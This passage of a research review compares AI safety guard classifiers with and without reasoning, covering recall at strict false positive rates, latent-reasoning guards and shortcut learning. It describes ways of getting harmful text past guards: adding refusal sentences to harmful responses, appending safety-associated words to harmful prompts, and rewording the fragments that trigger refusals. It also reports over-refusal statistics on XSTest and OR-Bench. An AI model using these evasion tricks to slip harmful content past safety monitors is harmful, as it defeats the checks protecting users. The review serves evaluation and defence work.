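| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.8% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 28.3% |

Reasoning roughly halved the false alarms of both models, but both missed more harm. An operator could also reduce false alarms at the expense of missing more harm by raising the threshold, without any reasoning. Comparing recall at the same FPR shows whether reasoning does better than that. The next table gives averages over the nine safety sets, in percent, for the fine-tuned guard and all eight untuned models. The last three untuned models reason by default, and the researchers turned this off by giving them an empty block of reasoning.

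| Model | Accuracy, with / without reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR, with / without | Recall at 5% FPR, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 80.6 / 76.9 | 13.8 / 40.0 | 46.0 / 62.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 65.8 / 54.5 | 3.6 / 21.7 | 20.9 / 41.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.7 / 80.0 | 29.5 / 31.8 | 55.1 / 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9 / 78.6 | 21.7 / 33.5 | 52.8 / 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9 / 79.4 | 30.4 / 32.6 | 59.7 / 62.3 |
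| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8 / 80.5 | 24.1 / 36.1 | 57.8 / 62.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 / 80.4 | 8.1 / 31.7 | 40.2 / 59.1 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 / 81.7 | 16.1 / 39.8 | 49.6 / 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 80.2 / 81.9 | 22.3 / 39.9 | 54.9 / 63.4 |

Reasoning improved accuracy in seven of the nine cases, but lowered recall at both fixed FPRs in all nine. For the five general models, the study also reports recall at a lenient FPR of 15%. Reasoning lowered it for four and made no difference for Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers write that reasoning does better once an operator can accept more false alarms, but on the safety averages it still did no better at 15%.

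The drop in false alarms for Llama and Qwen therefore looks like a change of threshold, not an improvement in distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Such an improvement should have raised recall at the same false positive rate.

Reasoning doesn't always lower recall at a strict threshold. In the study's hallucination detection task, where the model checks whether a given text supports an answer, reasoning raised QwQ's recall at 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6% on questions about Covid. QwQ's FPR on that set was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so it made few confident false alarms that could outrank correct detections. Reasoning may help more when the model has a text to check against than when it has to guess what a user intends. But averaged over all the hallucination detection test sets, reasoning also lowered recall at 1% FPR.

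### Why LeanGuard showed no accuracy gain

Na found that reasoning made no difference to F1, while the Apple study found a 3.6-point gain in accuracy for its fine-tuned guard. Both used GuardReasoner's data. Their results most likely differ because of how they trained the version that doesn't reason.

Na trained a separate label-only model. Apple's researchers describe training a single model for three passes on about 127,600 examples, all with reasoning before the label. To test it without reasoning, they had it give the label immediately, which it hadn't been trained to do.

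The effect of this training supports that explanation. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B was more accurate without reasoning. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy with reasoning by 2.9 points and lowered its accuracy without reasoning by 3.1 points. The later advantage of reasoning therefore comes at least as much from the drop in accuracy without reasoning as from the gain with it.

Much of that damage seems to come from a badly placed threshold. Two sets, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, account for about four-fifths of the net accuracy gain, and neither was designed to include lookalikes. On OpenAI Moderation, the guard's accuracy was 66.6% without reasoning and 81.4% with it. But if the threshold without reasoning is raised until the FPR is 5%, recall is 74.9% and accuracy is about 89%. The same change on ToxicChat gives an accuracy of about 94%, compared with 92.6% for reasoning at its default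 threshold. With reasoning, accuracy at a 5% FPR is only about 83% on OpenAI Moderation and 92% on ToxicChat. An operator would have to choose the threshold on separate data, so the real improvement might be smaller, but the mode without reasoning clearly ranked the items better.

One of the nine sets, WildGuardTest's responses, may also have the wrong labels. The reported rates imply that about 44% of the responses were harmful, the same share as for the prompts, but scores on this benchmark in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) imply that the true share is less than a quarter. Apple's researchers may have compared verdicts on the responses with labels for the prompts. Leaving out this set would reduce the accuracy gain to just under 3 points and barely change the gap in recall.

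At a strict threshold (1% false positive rate), the study's guard did far better without reasoning, even though it had been trained only to label after reasoning. A guard trained to give labels directly might have done better still.

LeanGuard reports similar results. At a false positive rate of 1%, Na's encoder had a recall of 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard. These figures are close to Apple's 40.0% and 13.8%. However, the encoder also has a different architecture and newer pretraining, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to reasoning.

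The most informative comparison would measure recall at a 1% false positive rate for two versions of the same base model, one trained with reasoning and one without, but neither study reports this. Na trained both versions of Llama 3.2 1B but published only their F1 scores. Measuring their recall at a strict threshold would need no new training.

### Attempts to recover the lost recall

The Apple researchers' main remedy is to run a model both with and without reasoning and average the two scores. A confident mistake made with reasoning then counts for less if the other mode disagrees. This worked well for hallucination detection, where QwQ's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 39.2% with reasoning, 51.8% without it and 58.0% with the average. The average was also as accurate as reasoning alone.

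The results for safety are weaker. Across the five general models, averaging raised recall at 1% FPR by at most 1.3 points compared with running without reasoning, and lowered it for two models, by 1.7 and 3.1 points. It improved accuracy in four of the five. An operator who needs a very low FPR would therefore spend more compute on reasoning for little gain. The study doesn't report results with averaging for the fine-tuned guard, which had the most room to improve.

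The researchers also tried three changes to the prompt:

- They told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were, for example, at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised recall at 1% FPR with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The mode without reasoning still did better overall.
- They asked Llama 3 8B to give reasons for both verdicts before choosing one, much as ARBITER does. On AegisSafetyTest, recall rose from 15.9% to about 21%, still far below the 44.0% it reached without reasoning. This set allows only one false alarm at 1% FPR, so the result is a weak test of the idea.
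- They asked QwQ to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Using that number as the score gave a recall of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without it. Using the probability of the label under the same prompt gave 16.8% and 30.6%.

Stated confidence does badly partly because it comes in coarse steps, and no threshold can separate items that a model gives the same number. Reasoning helped only with this kind of score. The first result suggests that some of the loss from reasoning depends on the instructions, so the gap found in any one experiment could change with different instructions.

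### Error rates of current guards

More recent comparisons cover newer guards, but they mostly use default thresholds. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on English and Chinese text. The harmful prompts, many of them disguised attacks, came from a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones came from real chatbot conversations. Four models answered the prompts so that the guards could also judge the final responses and the chains of thought behind them. Three other language models voted on the correct labels, which agreed well with human judgments on a sample of 1,000 (Cohen's kappa of 0.84).

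The table shows F1 for four of the stronger guards. Two of them explain their verdicts.

| Guard | Gives reasons | Prompts | Final responses | Chains of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | No | 91.2 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 88.4 | 83.6 | 75.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Yes | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 87.0 | 81.4 | 79.6 |

PolyGuard, which only gives labels, was the best guard on prompts, with an FPR of 9.1% and a miss rate of 9.6%. YuFeng-XGuard had the best balance of the two rates on final responses (14.8% and 10.6%) and on chains of thought (15.8% and 13.7%). It shares a base model with Qwen3Guard, but Alibaba trained it on more than twice as many examples, so its lead on responses could come from the extra data. Wu and colleagues also don't say whether it writes its explanation before or after the label, and an explanation written afterwards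 can't have improved the label.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons over a policy that the operator supplies. Its miss rate was considerably higher than its false positive rate. For example, it passed crude sexual content because the text was comic fiction. It also raised avoidable false alarms, such as flagging a harmless question about investment products because it mistook a general overview for unqualified financial advice. On prompts hidden in ciphers and other encodings, its F1 was only 15, so reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model can decode such prompts as o1 did.

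Even the best of these error rates would be too high for most services. If PolyGuard performed equally well on the million requests above, it would catch about 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful ones and raise about 90,000 false alarms. The study doesn't report recall at a fixed FPR, so we don't know how much harm each guard would catch if its operator reduced false alarms to an acceptable level.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* has similar limits. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, worked with NVIDIA to test guards on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. It ran three guards with reasoning on and off: IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. It reports recall separately from specificity, the share of harmless prompts a guard allows (100% minus the FPR). Some guards caught more harm but also blocked more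 harmless prompts, while others did the reverse. But Artificial Analysis used each guard's default verdict, so a guard's results with reasoning on and off could differ because its threshold changed, as seems to have happened with Llama and Qwen in the Apple study.

Current guards still flag safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3.5, released in June 2026, scored 0.85 for both accuracy and F1 on XSTest's prompts. These figures imply that it flagged between 18% and 28% of the 250 safe questions. On three collections of harmless questions about images and documents, its false positive rate was between 0.1% and 6%. NVIDIA probably got these results without reasoning, since it describes reasoning as part of a separate mode for custom policies.

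NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* recommends leaving reasoning off for standard safety categories, where it describes this faster mode as very effective, and turning it on for complex or unfamiliar policies.

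## Does the reasoning have to be written out?

Writing out reasons is slow. Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER, the guard that generates arguments for both sides before deciding, takes 0.66 seconds per request, about ten times as long as a guard that doesn't reason. Several groups have therefore trained guards on written reasoning but had them classify requests without writing any. These guards also help show where the gains of reasoning guards come from, because if a guard is just as accurate when it writes nothing, the writing can't be what makes it accurate.

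### What written reasons can add

Na discusses a theoretical argument that reasoning is redundant. Call the request X, the correct label Y and the guard's written reasons R.

1. The guard writes R from X alone. It may choose its words with some randomness, and it may recall facts it learned in training, but it can't see Y or look anything up.
2. Someone who already knows X therefore learns nothing more about Y by reading R. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; R | X) = 0. The left side measures how much R reduces uncertainty about Y once X is known.
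3. So a judge with unlimited computing power would be equally accurate with or without R.

The argument is valid, but real guards have limited computing power. The numbers 47 and 86 determine their product, so working it out on paper adds no information, yet most people need the paper. Na accepts this point and calls the argument almost true by definition, because it concerns information, not computation.

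A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A guard that outputs only a label therefore has to classify the input in roughly one pass. A reasoning guard makes another pass for every token it writes, and each pass can build on the text already written, so the written reasoning can hold intermediate results.

Whether writing out the reasoning helps depends on the request. One pass should be enough for the question about killing a Python process, since the guard only has to read "kill" together with "Python process". But suppose a pharmacy's chatbot may give morphine doses to staff but not to the public, and its policy treats new employees as the public for their first 90 days. An employee who started on September 1 asks for a dose on November 20. The guard has to count the days (80), conclude that the policy still treats the employee as the public,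 and then apply the rule. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so writing them down could help a lot.

The first premise also fails during training, because GPT-4o was given the correct labels when it wrote the reasoning for GuardReasoner's training examples. That reasoning can add information even if the reasoning GuardReasoner later generates does not.

### Is harm usually a one-step decision?

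Na argues that classifying a text as harmful or harmless is a nearly linear decision, with no series of steps that a chain of thought could help with. The evidence is a single score, computed as a weighted sum of the numbers that LeanGuard's encoder produces for a text (a one-dimensional linear projection). This score separates harmful from harmless items with an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.926, which means that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

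This is weaker evidence than it sounds. LeanGuard chooses its labels with a linear classifier, so training pushes the encoder to produce numbers that a weighted sum can separate. The layers before the classifier do the difficult part, such as determining what "kill" means in context. Like LeanGuard's F1, the result suggests that one pass through the network is usually enough, but it doesn't suggest that the decision is simple.

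AUC can also hide failures on lookalikes. If 5% of the harmless items were lookalikes and the score ranked all of them above every harmful item, the AUC would fall by at most 0.05.

Na's argument is consistent with research on other tasks. Na cites *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, in which Sprague and colleagues (2025) found that chain of thought brings large gains almost only in mathematics and symbolic tasks. Similarly, Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning helped the small judges they tested far more with mathematics and code than with safety.

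Na expects reasoning to help guards too when a policy takes several steps to apply, when its rules interact, or when the guard has to look something up. The pharmacy case is one example, but most lookalikes in XSTest are just single short questions with one misleading feature.

### Training on reasons but writing only labels

*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4B guard model from Ant Group that is trained on written reasoning but outputs only labels. A larger model, GLM-5.1, annotated the training data of about 812,000 prompts and responses. For each one, it wrote a chain of thought, then labeled the user's intent (normal, risky or attack), the category of harm and the verdict (safe, unsafe or borderline). At run time, DT-Guard outputs the intent, category and verdict, in that order.

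The researchers tried several ways of mixing reasons into the training. They then had the model answer each training example three times and trained it further on the ones that were hard for it. All the scores below are F1 scores, measured without the model writing out its reasons at run time. The average covers ten sets of prompts and seven sets of responses, with prompts and responses weighted equally.

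| Training | Average | XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| Reasons for every example | 82.8 | 84.7 |
| Reasons for half the examples | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Reasons for all borderline examples and half the rest | 86.0 | 93.6 |
| The same, plus more training on examples it got wrong every time | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| The same, plus preference training on examples it sometimes got wrong | 87.8 | 92.9 |

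In *DT-Guard*, training the guard on reasons for every example made it perform worse than training on labels alone. The paper's explanation is that the model learns to rely on reasons that it then isn't allowed to write. Apple's guard probably had the same problem when it had to label without reasoning. But *DT-Guard* doesn't report how the guard it trained this way performs when it writes its reasons, so the explanation remains a guess.

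Concentrating the reasons on borderline examples worked better. It raised the average by only 0.4 points over labels alone but raised the XSTest score by 6 points, as one would expect if reasons mainly teach a guard about unclear cases. The next stage of training erased that 6-point gain, and the last stage restored most of it. Because the score changes this much between stages, it is weak evidence for the effect of any one stage.

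The last two stages added 1.8 points to the average, but there is no label-only version to compare them with. A guard trained only on labels could also get extra training on the examples that are hard for it, and might gain as much. DT-Guard also isn't entirely free of written reasoning, because it names the intent and the category before the verdict. The verdict can therefore build on them, much as it would on a very short chain of thought.

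### Vectors that argue for "safe" and "unsafe"

Islam and colleagues replaced ARBITER's written arguments with internal vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token. Their new guard, LR-GUARD, adds 32 placeholder tokens after the request. Eight stand for the case that the request is safe, eight for the case that it is unsafe, and sixteen for comparing the two. The model processes all 32 in a single pass, then writes its verdict and any phrases that make the request harmful.

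ARBITER acts as the teacher. Training pushes each group of LR-GUARD's vectors towards ARBITER's internal state for the matching piece of text:

alignment loss = Σ [1 − cos(hᵢ, zᵢ)], summed over the safe case, the unsafe case and the comparison

Here hᵢ summarizes ARBITER's vectors for one piece of text and zᵢ summarizes LR-GUARD's vectors for the same piece. When the two point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and this loss is zero. LR-GUARD also learns from the correct labels and from ARBITER's probability for each label. When ARBITER's label is wrong, training leaves out its verdict and comparison and gives its two cases a quarter of their usual weight. A separate component learns to turn the vectors back into text so that people can read the reasoning.

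Both guards were trained on WildGuard's data, and their results on lookalikes are very close. WildJailbreak contains harmful and harmless prompts written in the style of attacks.

| Test | Measure | ARBITER (written) | LR-GUARD (vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | FPR | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| XSTest | Recall | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| WildJailbreak | FPR | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| WildJailbreak | Recall | 96.2% | 96.7% |

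On XSTest, LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 10 of the 250 safe questions, two fewer than ARBITER, but missed 9 of the 200 unsafe ones, three more. On WildJailbreak, it caught slightly more harm than ARBITER and raised slightly more false alarms. These look like small shifts in threshold rather than a real difference in ability. LR-GUARD's F1 is higher in six of the nine combinations of training and test data, and 0.2 points higher on average across all nine. It is also about 19 times faster when handling one request at a time.

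ARBITER's written arguments therefore seem unnecessary at run time, at least on these tests. It is less clear whether LR-GUARD still argues both sides internally. To test whether the vectors affect the verdict, Islam and colleagues replaced those for one request with those from another. When the second request had the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident of the correct answer, so the vectors do have an effect. But when the second request had the same label, the guard became more confident on average. An argument about one request shouldn't be good support for a verdict on another, so the vectors may mostly carry a general signal of "safe" or "unsafe", which would transfer between requests.

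### Guards that reason in a sequence of vectors

Other latent-reasoning guards, which reason in vectors instead of words, still work step by step. After each step, the model feeds its last vector directly back in as the next input, so each step can build on the one before, as in a written chain.

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) introduces CoLaGuard, a model trained on GuardReasoner's training data. The model first learns to write its reasons in full. Training then replaces the written steps with vectors one at a time, starting with the first and continuing up to six, and finally removes any remaining text. The 8B CoLaGuard model's average F1 on prompts and responses is 83.78, compared with 83.77 for a GuardReasoner model that writes its reasons. It takes 0.34 seconds per request instead of 4.4.

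*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison. It tests three ways of further training the finished GuardReasoner models, with matched settings. The table shows average F1 for harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals.

| Further training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors in place of reasons | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |
| Written reasons | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
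| Labels only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |

The vectors do best at every model size, while written reasons and labels alone score close to each other. Detecting refusals accounts for about 70% of the vectors' lead over labels alone at 1B and 3B, and 45% at 8B. On harmful requests, labels alone beat written reasons by about a point at 3B and 8B, and match the vectors at 3B. These figures come from single representative runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

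The 8B version of REALGUARD also needs very few steps. It sets its own number of steps and uses 1.6 vectors on average, while GuardReasoner writes about 269 tokens of reasoning. If those tokens were necessary, replacing them with so few vectors should have reduced accuracy somewhat.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with chat models in *More Thinking, Less Talking*. They point out that written safety reasoning can leak harmful details and show attackers how a model decides. They argue that a small change to a model's weights can approximate the corrective effect of such reasoning, and they train the model to make that change permanent so that it reaches a safe conclusion in one pass. Their method lowers the success rate of jailbreaks by 43% compared with strong baselines. We can't infer from jailbreak resistance alone how a model handles lookalikes.

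### Does the gain come from training or from deliberation?

If a guard gives its label immediately and still keeps the gain that came with reasoning, the gain must come from training. Training on written reasons may have taught the guard which features of a request matter, so that it can use them without writing out its reasoning. AprielGuard fits this explanation because it did no worse on XSTest without its reasons. NVIDIA's guard with optional reasoning also fits.

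LR-GUARD also fits it fairly well. It processes its vectors in parallel, so they give it no more sequential steps before the verdict than a label-only guard has, but it matches ARBITER, which writes out its arguments first.

The inference is less secure for CoLaGuard and REALGUARD, whose vectors follow one another. They may deliberate at run time without anyone being able to read it. Sai and colleagues tested this by cutting CoLaGuard's steps short:

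| Vectors used | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 80.92 | 82.31 | 82.43 | 83.78 |

The guard's weights are the same throughout, so the rise of almost 3 points counts against the view that training explains everything. Sai and colleagues also found that the vectors for harmful and harmless items start out fairly similar and move apart with each step, as if the verdict were still forming. But the guard was always trained with six steps, so the drop when it is stopped early could come from that mismatch rather than from a loss of useful deliberation. Training separate versions with zero, two and four steps would show which explanation is right.

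With no steps, CoLaGuard still beats Llama Guard 3 by more than 5 points, which Sai and colleagues attribute to training on reasons. But the two guards had different training data, and WildGuard, which learned only from labels, averages 82.5 on the same tests, higher than CoLaGuard with no steps. So a gain that remains without written reasoning must come from training, but not necessarily from the reasons in the training data. The REALGUARD experiments can't isolate the effect of those reasons either, because even the label-only version started from a model already trained on GPT-4o's reasons.

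Stronger evidence against a training-only account would be a gain that appears only when the guard reasons at run time, even compared with a properly trained label-only version. The gain would also be largest on requests that take several steps to judge, and Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, report something close to this. They gave general models a list of rules and a request that broke one of them, then deleted that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and its thinking version did so in 82%. Reasoning at run time does seem to help with this task, which is closer to the pharmacy case than to the Python question because the model has to check a request against a particular list of rules.

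Even then, the reasoning may not need to be in words. Li and colleagues trained a 4B guard to work through such lists using 10 vectors. It was nearly as accurate as full written reasoning, with about a fifth of the delay. Part of the training matches the guard's internal state, just before the verdict, to that of a teacher that has written out its reasons. Without that part, accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

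## Do guards that reason still react to surface cues?

A guard can be accurate without understanding harm, because surface cues usually correlate with the right label. A more direct test of understanding is to change a cue while keeping the meaning, such as replacing "kill" with "terminate" in the Python question, and see whether the verdict changes.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) automates this test for chatbot responses. One language model rewrites a response in several ways, another discards any version whose meaning has changed, and the guard scores the rest. A guard that judged only meaning would give every version the same score, but so would a guard that flags everything. A good test therefore also needs edits that change the meaning.

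### Refusal language as a sign of safety

The most relevant test of reasoning guards is *When Refusal Looks Safe*, an August 2026 audit by Feng, Zang and colleagues. They first counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in two training sets.

| Response and label | WildGuard's data | GuardReasoner's data |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
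| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

This pattern arises because developers of such datasets often get harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without that training. As a result, a guard that called every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would match 89% of these labels in WildGuard's data and 93% in GuardReasoner's. But it would fail on a response that contains both refusal language and harmful content.

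To see whether guards had learned this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to the start of each of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, without changing the harmful content. They tried three refusals and counted a response as flipped if the guard originally flagged it but passed it with at least one of them added. As a control, they repeated this with three sentences that express no refusal. The last three columns are percentages of all 282 harmful responses.

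| Guard | Reasoning guard | Training data | Caught originally | Flipped by refusal language | Flipped by control text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | No | WildGuard's | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | Yes | GuardReasoner's | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Yes | GuardReasoner's | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | No | Aegis 2.0 | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
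| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Yes | Based on Aegis 2.0 | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | No | Undisclosed | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | Undisclosed | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | No | Undisclosed | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | Undisclosed | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

The flip rates would be higher if they covered only the responses each guard originally caught. On that basis, refusal language flipped 56% of WildGuard's correct verdicts, 21% of GuardReasoner 8B's and about 8% of each Nemotron guard's. Refusal language affected the Nemotron guards little more than the control sentences did.

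### Reasoning, size or training data?

GuardReasoner 8B flipped less than half as often as WildGuard, although both learned from data in which refusals are almost always harmless. Size doesn't explain the difference, because GuardReasoner 1B also did better than the 7B WildGuard, and smaller guards generally did worse than larger ones in the same family. Reasoning may have helped, but GuardReasoner also has a different base model, more varied sources of data and extra training on hard cases, any of which could have made it less sensitive.

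Results from the two Nemotron guards suggest that training data matters more than reasoning. One guard reasons and the other only gives labels, yet their flip rates are almost the same. Aegis 2.0 added 5,200 safe responses written by a language model, many of which explain a danger, offer an alternative or redirect the conversation. Harmless responses take many forms in this data, so a guard trained on it gains less from using refusal language as a shortcut.

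This is still only a correlation across a few guards. Feng and colleagues also don't say whether they ran the Nemotron reasoning guard with reasoning turned on, and NVIDIA recommends leaving it off for standard safety categories. If it was off, the result is not evidence about reasoning at run time.

Llama Guard 3 8B shares a base model with GuardReasoner 8B and flipped less often in the table, but that ranking depends on the test. On 394 harmful responses from Aegis 2.0, Feng and colleagues also put the refusal at the end. This changed Llama Guard's verdict on 24% of the responses and GuardReasoner's on 14%, even though Llama Guard had initially caught only 51% and GuardReasoner 92%. WildGuard flipped on 55% to 59% wherever the refusal appeared, while the Nemotron guards were consistently among the least sensitive.

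A better experiment would be to train one base model on WildGuard's data with and without reasons, then add harmful responses containing refusal language to both training sets. Running Na's two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on these responses could partly answer the question without new training.

### What triggers the shortcut, and how to weaken it

The guards were reacting to more than a single word. When Feng and colleagues broke the refusal sentences into parts, a fragment that expressed no refusal flipped none of WildGuard's verdicts. A very short refusal flipped 5%, a complete one 21%, and a complete one with an apology 38%. WildGuard had apparently learned to recognize refusals in general and to treat them as evidence of safety. A surface cue can therefore be fairly abstract, and a guard may need some understanding of language to be misled by it.

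When refusal language flipped GuardReasoner 8B's verdict on harm, it also changed the guard's separate refusal label from compliance to refusal in only 42% of cases. Reclassifying the chatbot's response as a refusal therefore doesn't explain most of these errors.

Feng and colleagues weakened the shortcut without retraining the guards:

1. They gave each attention head and neuron, which are small parts of the network, a switch that could keep it or turn it off.
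2. They adjusted the switches so that the guard gave its correct answers with the kept parts, and its mistaken answers when they reversed every switch. A penalty limited how many parts they could turn off.
3. They permanently disabled the parts that were turned off.

Across seven guards (all except the two Nemotron models), the average flip rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average F1 barely changed. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The fix also worked on other datasets and on refusals later in the response, although the researchers developed it using only refusals at the start. The guards still recognized real refusals about as well as before, so that ability seems partly separate from the shortcut.

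The fix worked least well on the reasoning guards. GuardReasoner 8B's rate fell only from 16.0% to 8.5%, and the 1B version's from 21.7% to 11.7%. This may be because the researchers trained the switches to reproduce GuardReasoner's full output, including its reasons, and the verdict was only a small part of that. Islam and colleagues found a similar problem in the standard way of training reasoning guards. Some of the remaining flips may also come from general instability, since control sentences had flipped 5.7% of the 8B model's verdicts before the fix.

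### Word-level bias in prompts

Guards can learn similar shortcuts about prompts. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured how strongly each word *w* in a guard's training data goes with a label *y*, either safe or harmful:

LMI(*w*, *y*) = p(*w*, *y*) × log[p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*)]

This score, called local mutual information, is high for words that are common and appear mostly with one label. In WildGuard's data, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt are the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts are usually questions, while harmful ones are more often commands that begin with words such as "Write" or "Create".

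The researchers then created prompts that were just lists of words associated with harm. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally flagged more of these as the lists grew longer. This is weak evidence of a mistake, since a list of threatening words does suggest a topic and the right verdict is unclear.

A second experiment is more convincing because it leaves the harmful request intact. Tasawong and colleagues added words associated with safety to the end of 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench. With up to 100 added words, WildGuard let through as many as 20 of the prompts (about 3%) and NemoGuard as many as 135 (about 20%).

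Their figures also help explain why guards do well on XSTest. About 29% of the words in its safe questions are on WildGuard's safe list, close to the 33% in the guard's own training data. On OR-Bench's safe prompts, the figure is only 15%, and WildGuard raises many more false alarms. But question words can't account for all of its success on XSTest, because it catches 91.5% of the unsafe questions even though 36% of their words are on the safe list.

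Tasawong and colleagues tried to remove the bias by scoring each prompt again with its words shuffled, which destroys most of its meaning, and subtracting part of that score from the original. At full strength, correcting for harm-related words raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. A stricter threshold for flagging prompts would have a similar effect. Words like "bomb" are evidence of harm, though not proof, so a guard that discounts them will miss more harm unless it gets better at using the context.

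Written reasoning might make guards less likely to react to surface cues, but all six guards in the study gave only labels. Running a guard on the same altered prompts with reasoning turned on and then off would show whether it does.

Similar problems affect probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly (AUC 1.0) until the researchers removed the telltale vocabulary. The AUC then fell below 0.10, which means the probes usually scored harmless prompts as more harmful than harmful ones. This is a reason to be cautious about Na's argument that harm is a nearly linear decision, because a simple classifier's high AUC could partly reflect vocabulary.

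*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested when guards become confident by showing them XSTest prompts a tenth at a time. Existing guards often jumped from a low score to near certainty that a prompt was unsafe when a suspicious fragment appeared. The paper's own guard, which compares how well the whole text fits models of safe and unsafe text, changed its score more gradually. One word can change what a request means, so a sudden jump isn't necessarily an error. It matters more whether the score falls again when the rest of the prompt turns out to be harmless.

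### Finding the words that trigger a refusal

DDOR, from Zhou and colleagues, finds the words that trigger a refusal with delta debugging, an algorithm that programmers use to find the part of an input that crashes a program:

1. Split the refused prompt into two blocks.
2. Remove one block and send the rest to the model. If the model still refuses, continue with this shorter prompt.
3. If no removal leaves a prompt that the model refuses, split it into smaller blocks and try again.
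4. Stop when removing any remaining piece would end the refusal.

The program removes whole sentences first, then individual words. This takes about 11 queries for an XSTest question and 18 for a prompt from OR-Bench's hard subset.

Zhou and colleagues grouped 994 fragments that triggered refusals by GPT-5. The largest groups concerned illegal behavior (12%) and surveillance (11%), and typical fragments included "explosive device", "fake ransomware" and "obtain drugs". These phrases would sound suspicious on their own, so a model that refuses the bare phrase "obtain drugs" may still have considered the context when it refused the full prompt. The researchers accept that a fragment is enough to trigger a refusal but isn't necessarily the only cause.

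Repairing the prompt is a better test because it keeps the context. GPT-4o rewrites only the fragment in safer words with the same meaning, and the program checks whether the model now answers. The table shows how often each model refused prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset and the percentage of refusals on each test that these rewrites repaired.

| Model | OR-Bench prompts refused | Refusals repaired, OR-Bench | Refusals repaired, XSTest |
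|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8 | 40.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 | 66.2 | 45.8 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.4 | 45.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4 | 60.6 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.4 | 62.4 | 92.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 44.1 | 57.0 | 83.3 |

On average, repair worked for 52% of the refusals on OR-Bench and 86% on XSTest. Rewriting the whole prompt worked for more of them on OR-Bench (64%) but slightly fewer on XSTest (83%), and it usually changed the prompt's meaning more.

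The three OpenAI models reason before they answer, while these versions of Qwen and Gemma don't. But when the fragment was reworded, GPT-5 answered five-sixths of the XSTest questions it had refused. So reasoning models still make keyword-driven errors, at least on the few XSTest questions they refuse.

On OR-Bench, rewording helped the three OpenAI models less than the others. Their refusals might depend less on particular words, or OpenAI's safety rules may simply be stricter. Mislabelled prompts also affect the result. Zhou and colleagues had experts check 150 supposedly safe prompts from the hard subset and 150 toxic ones, and the published error rates imply that the experts judged 198 of the 300 harmful. They must therefore have judged at least 48 of the supposedly safe prompts, about a third, to be harmful. Getting a model to answer one of these counts as repairing a refusal, even though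 the request is harmful.

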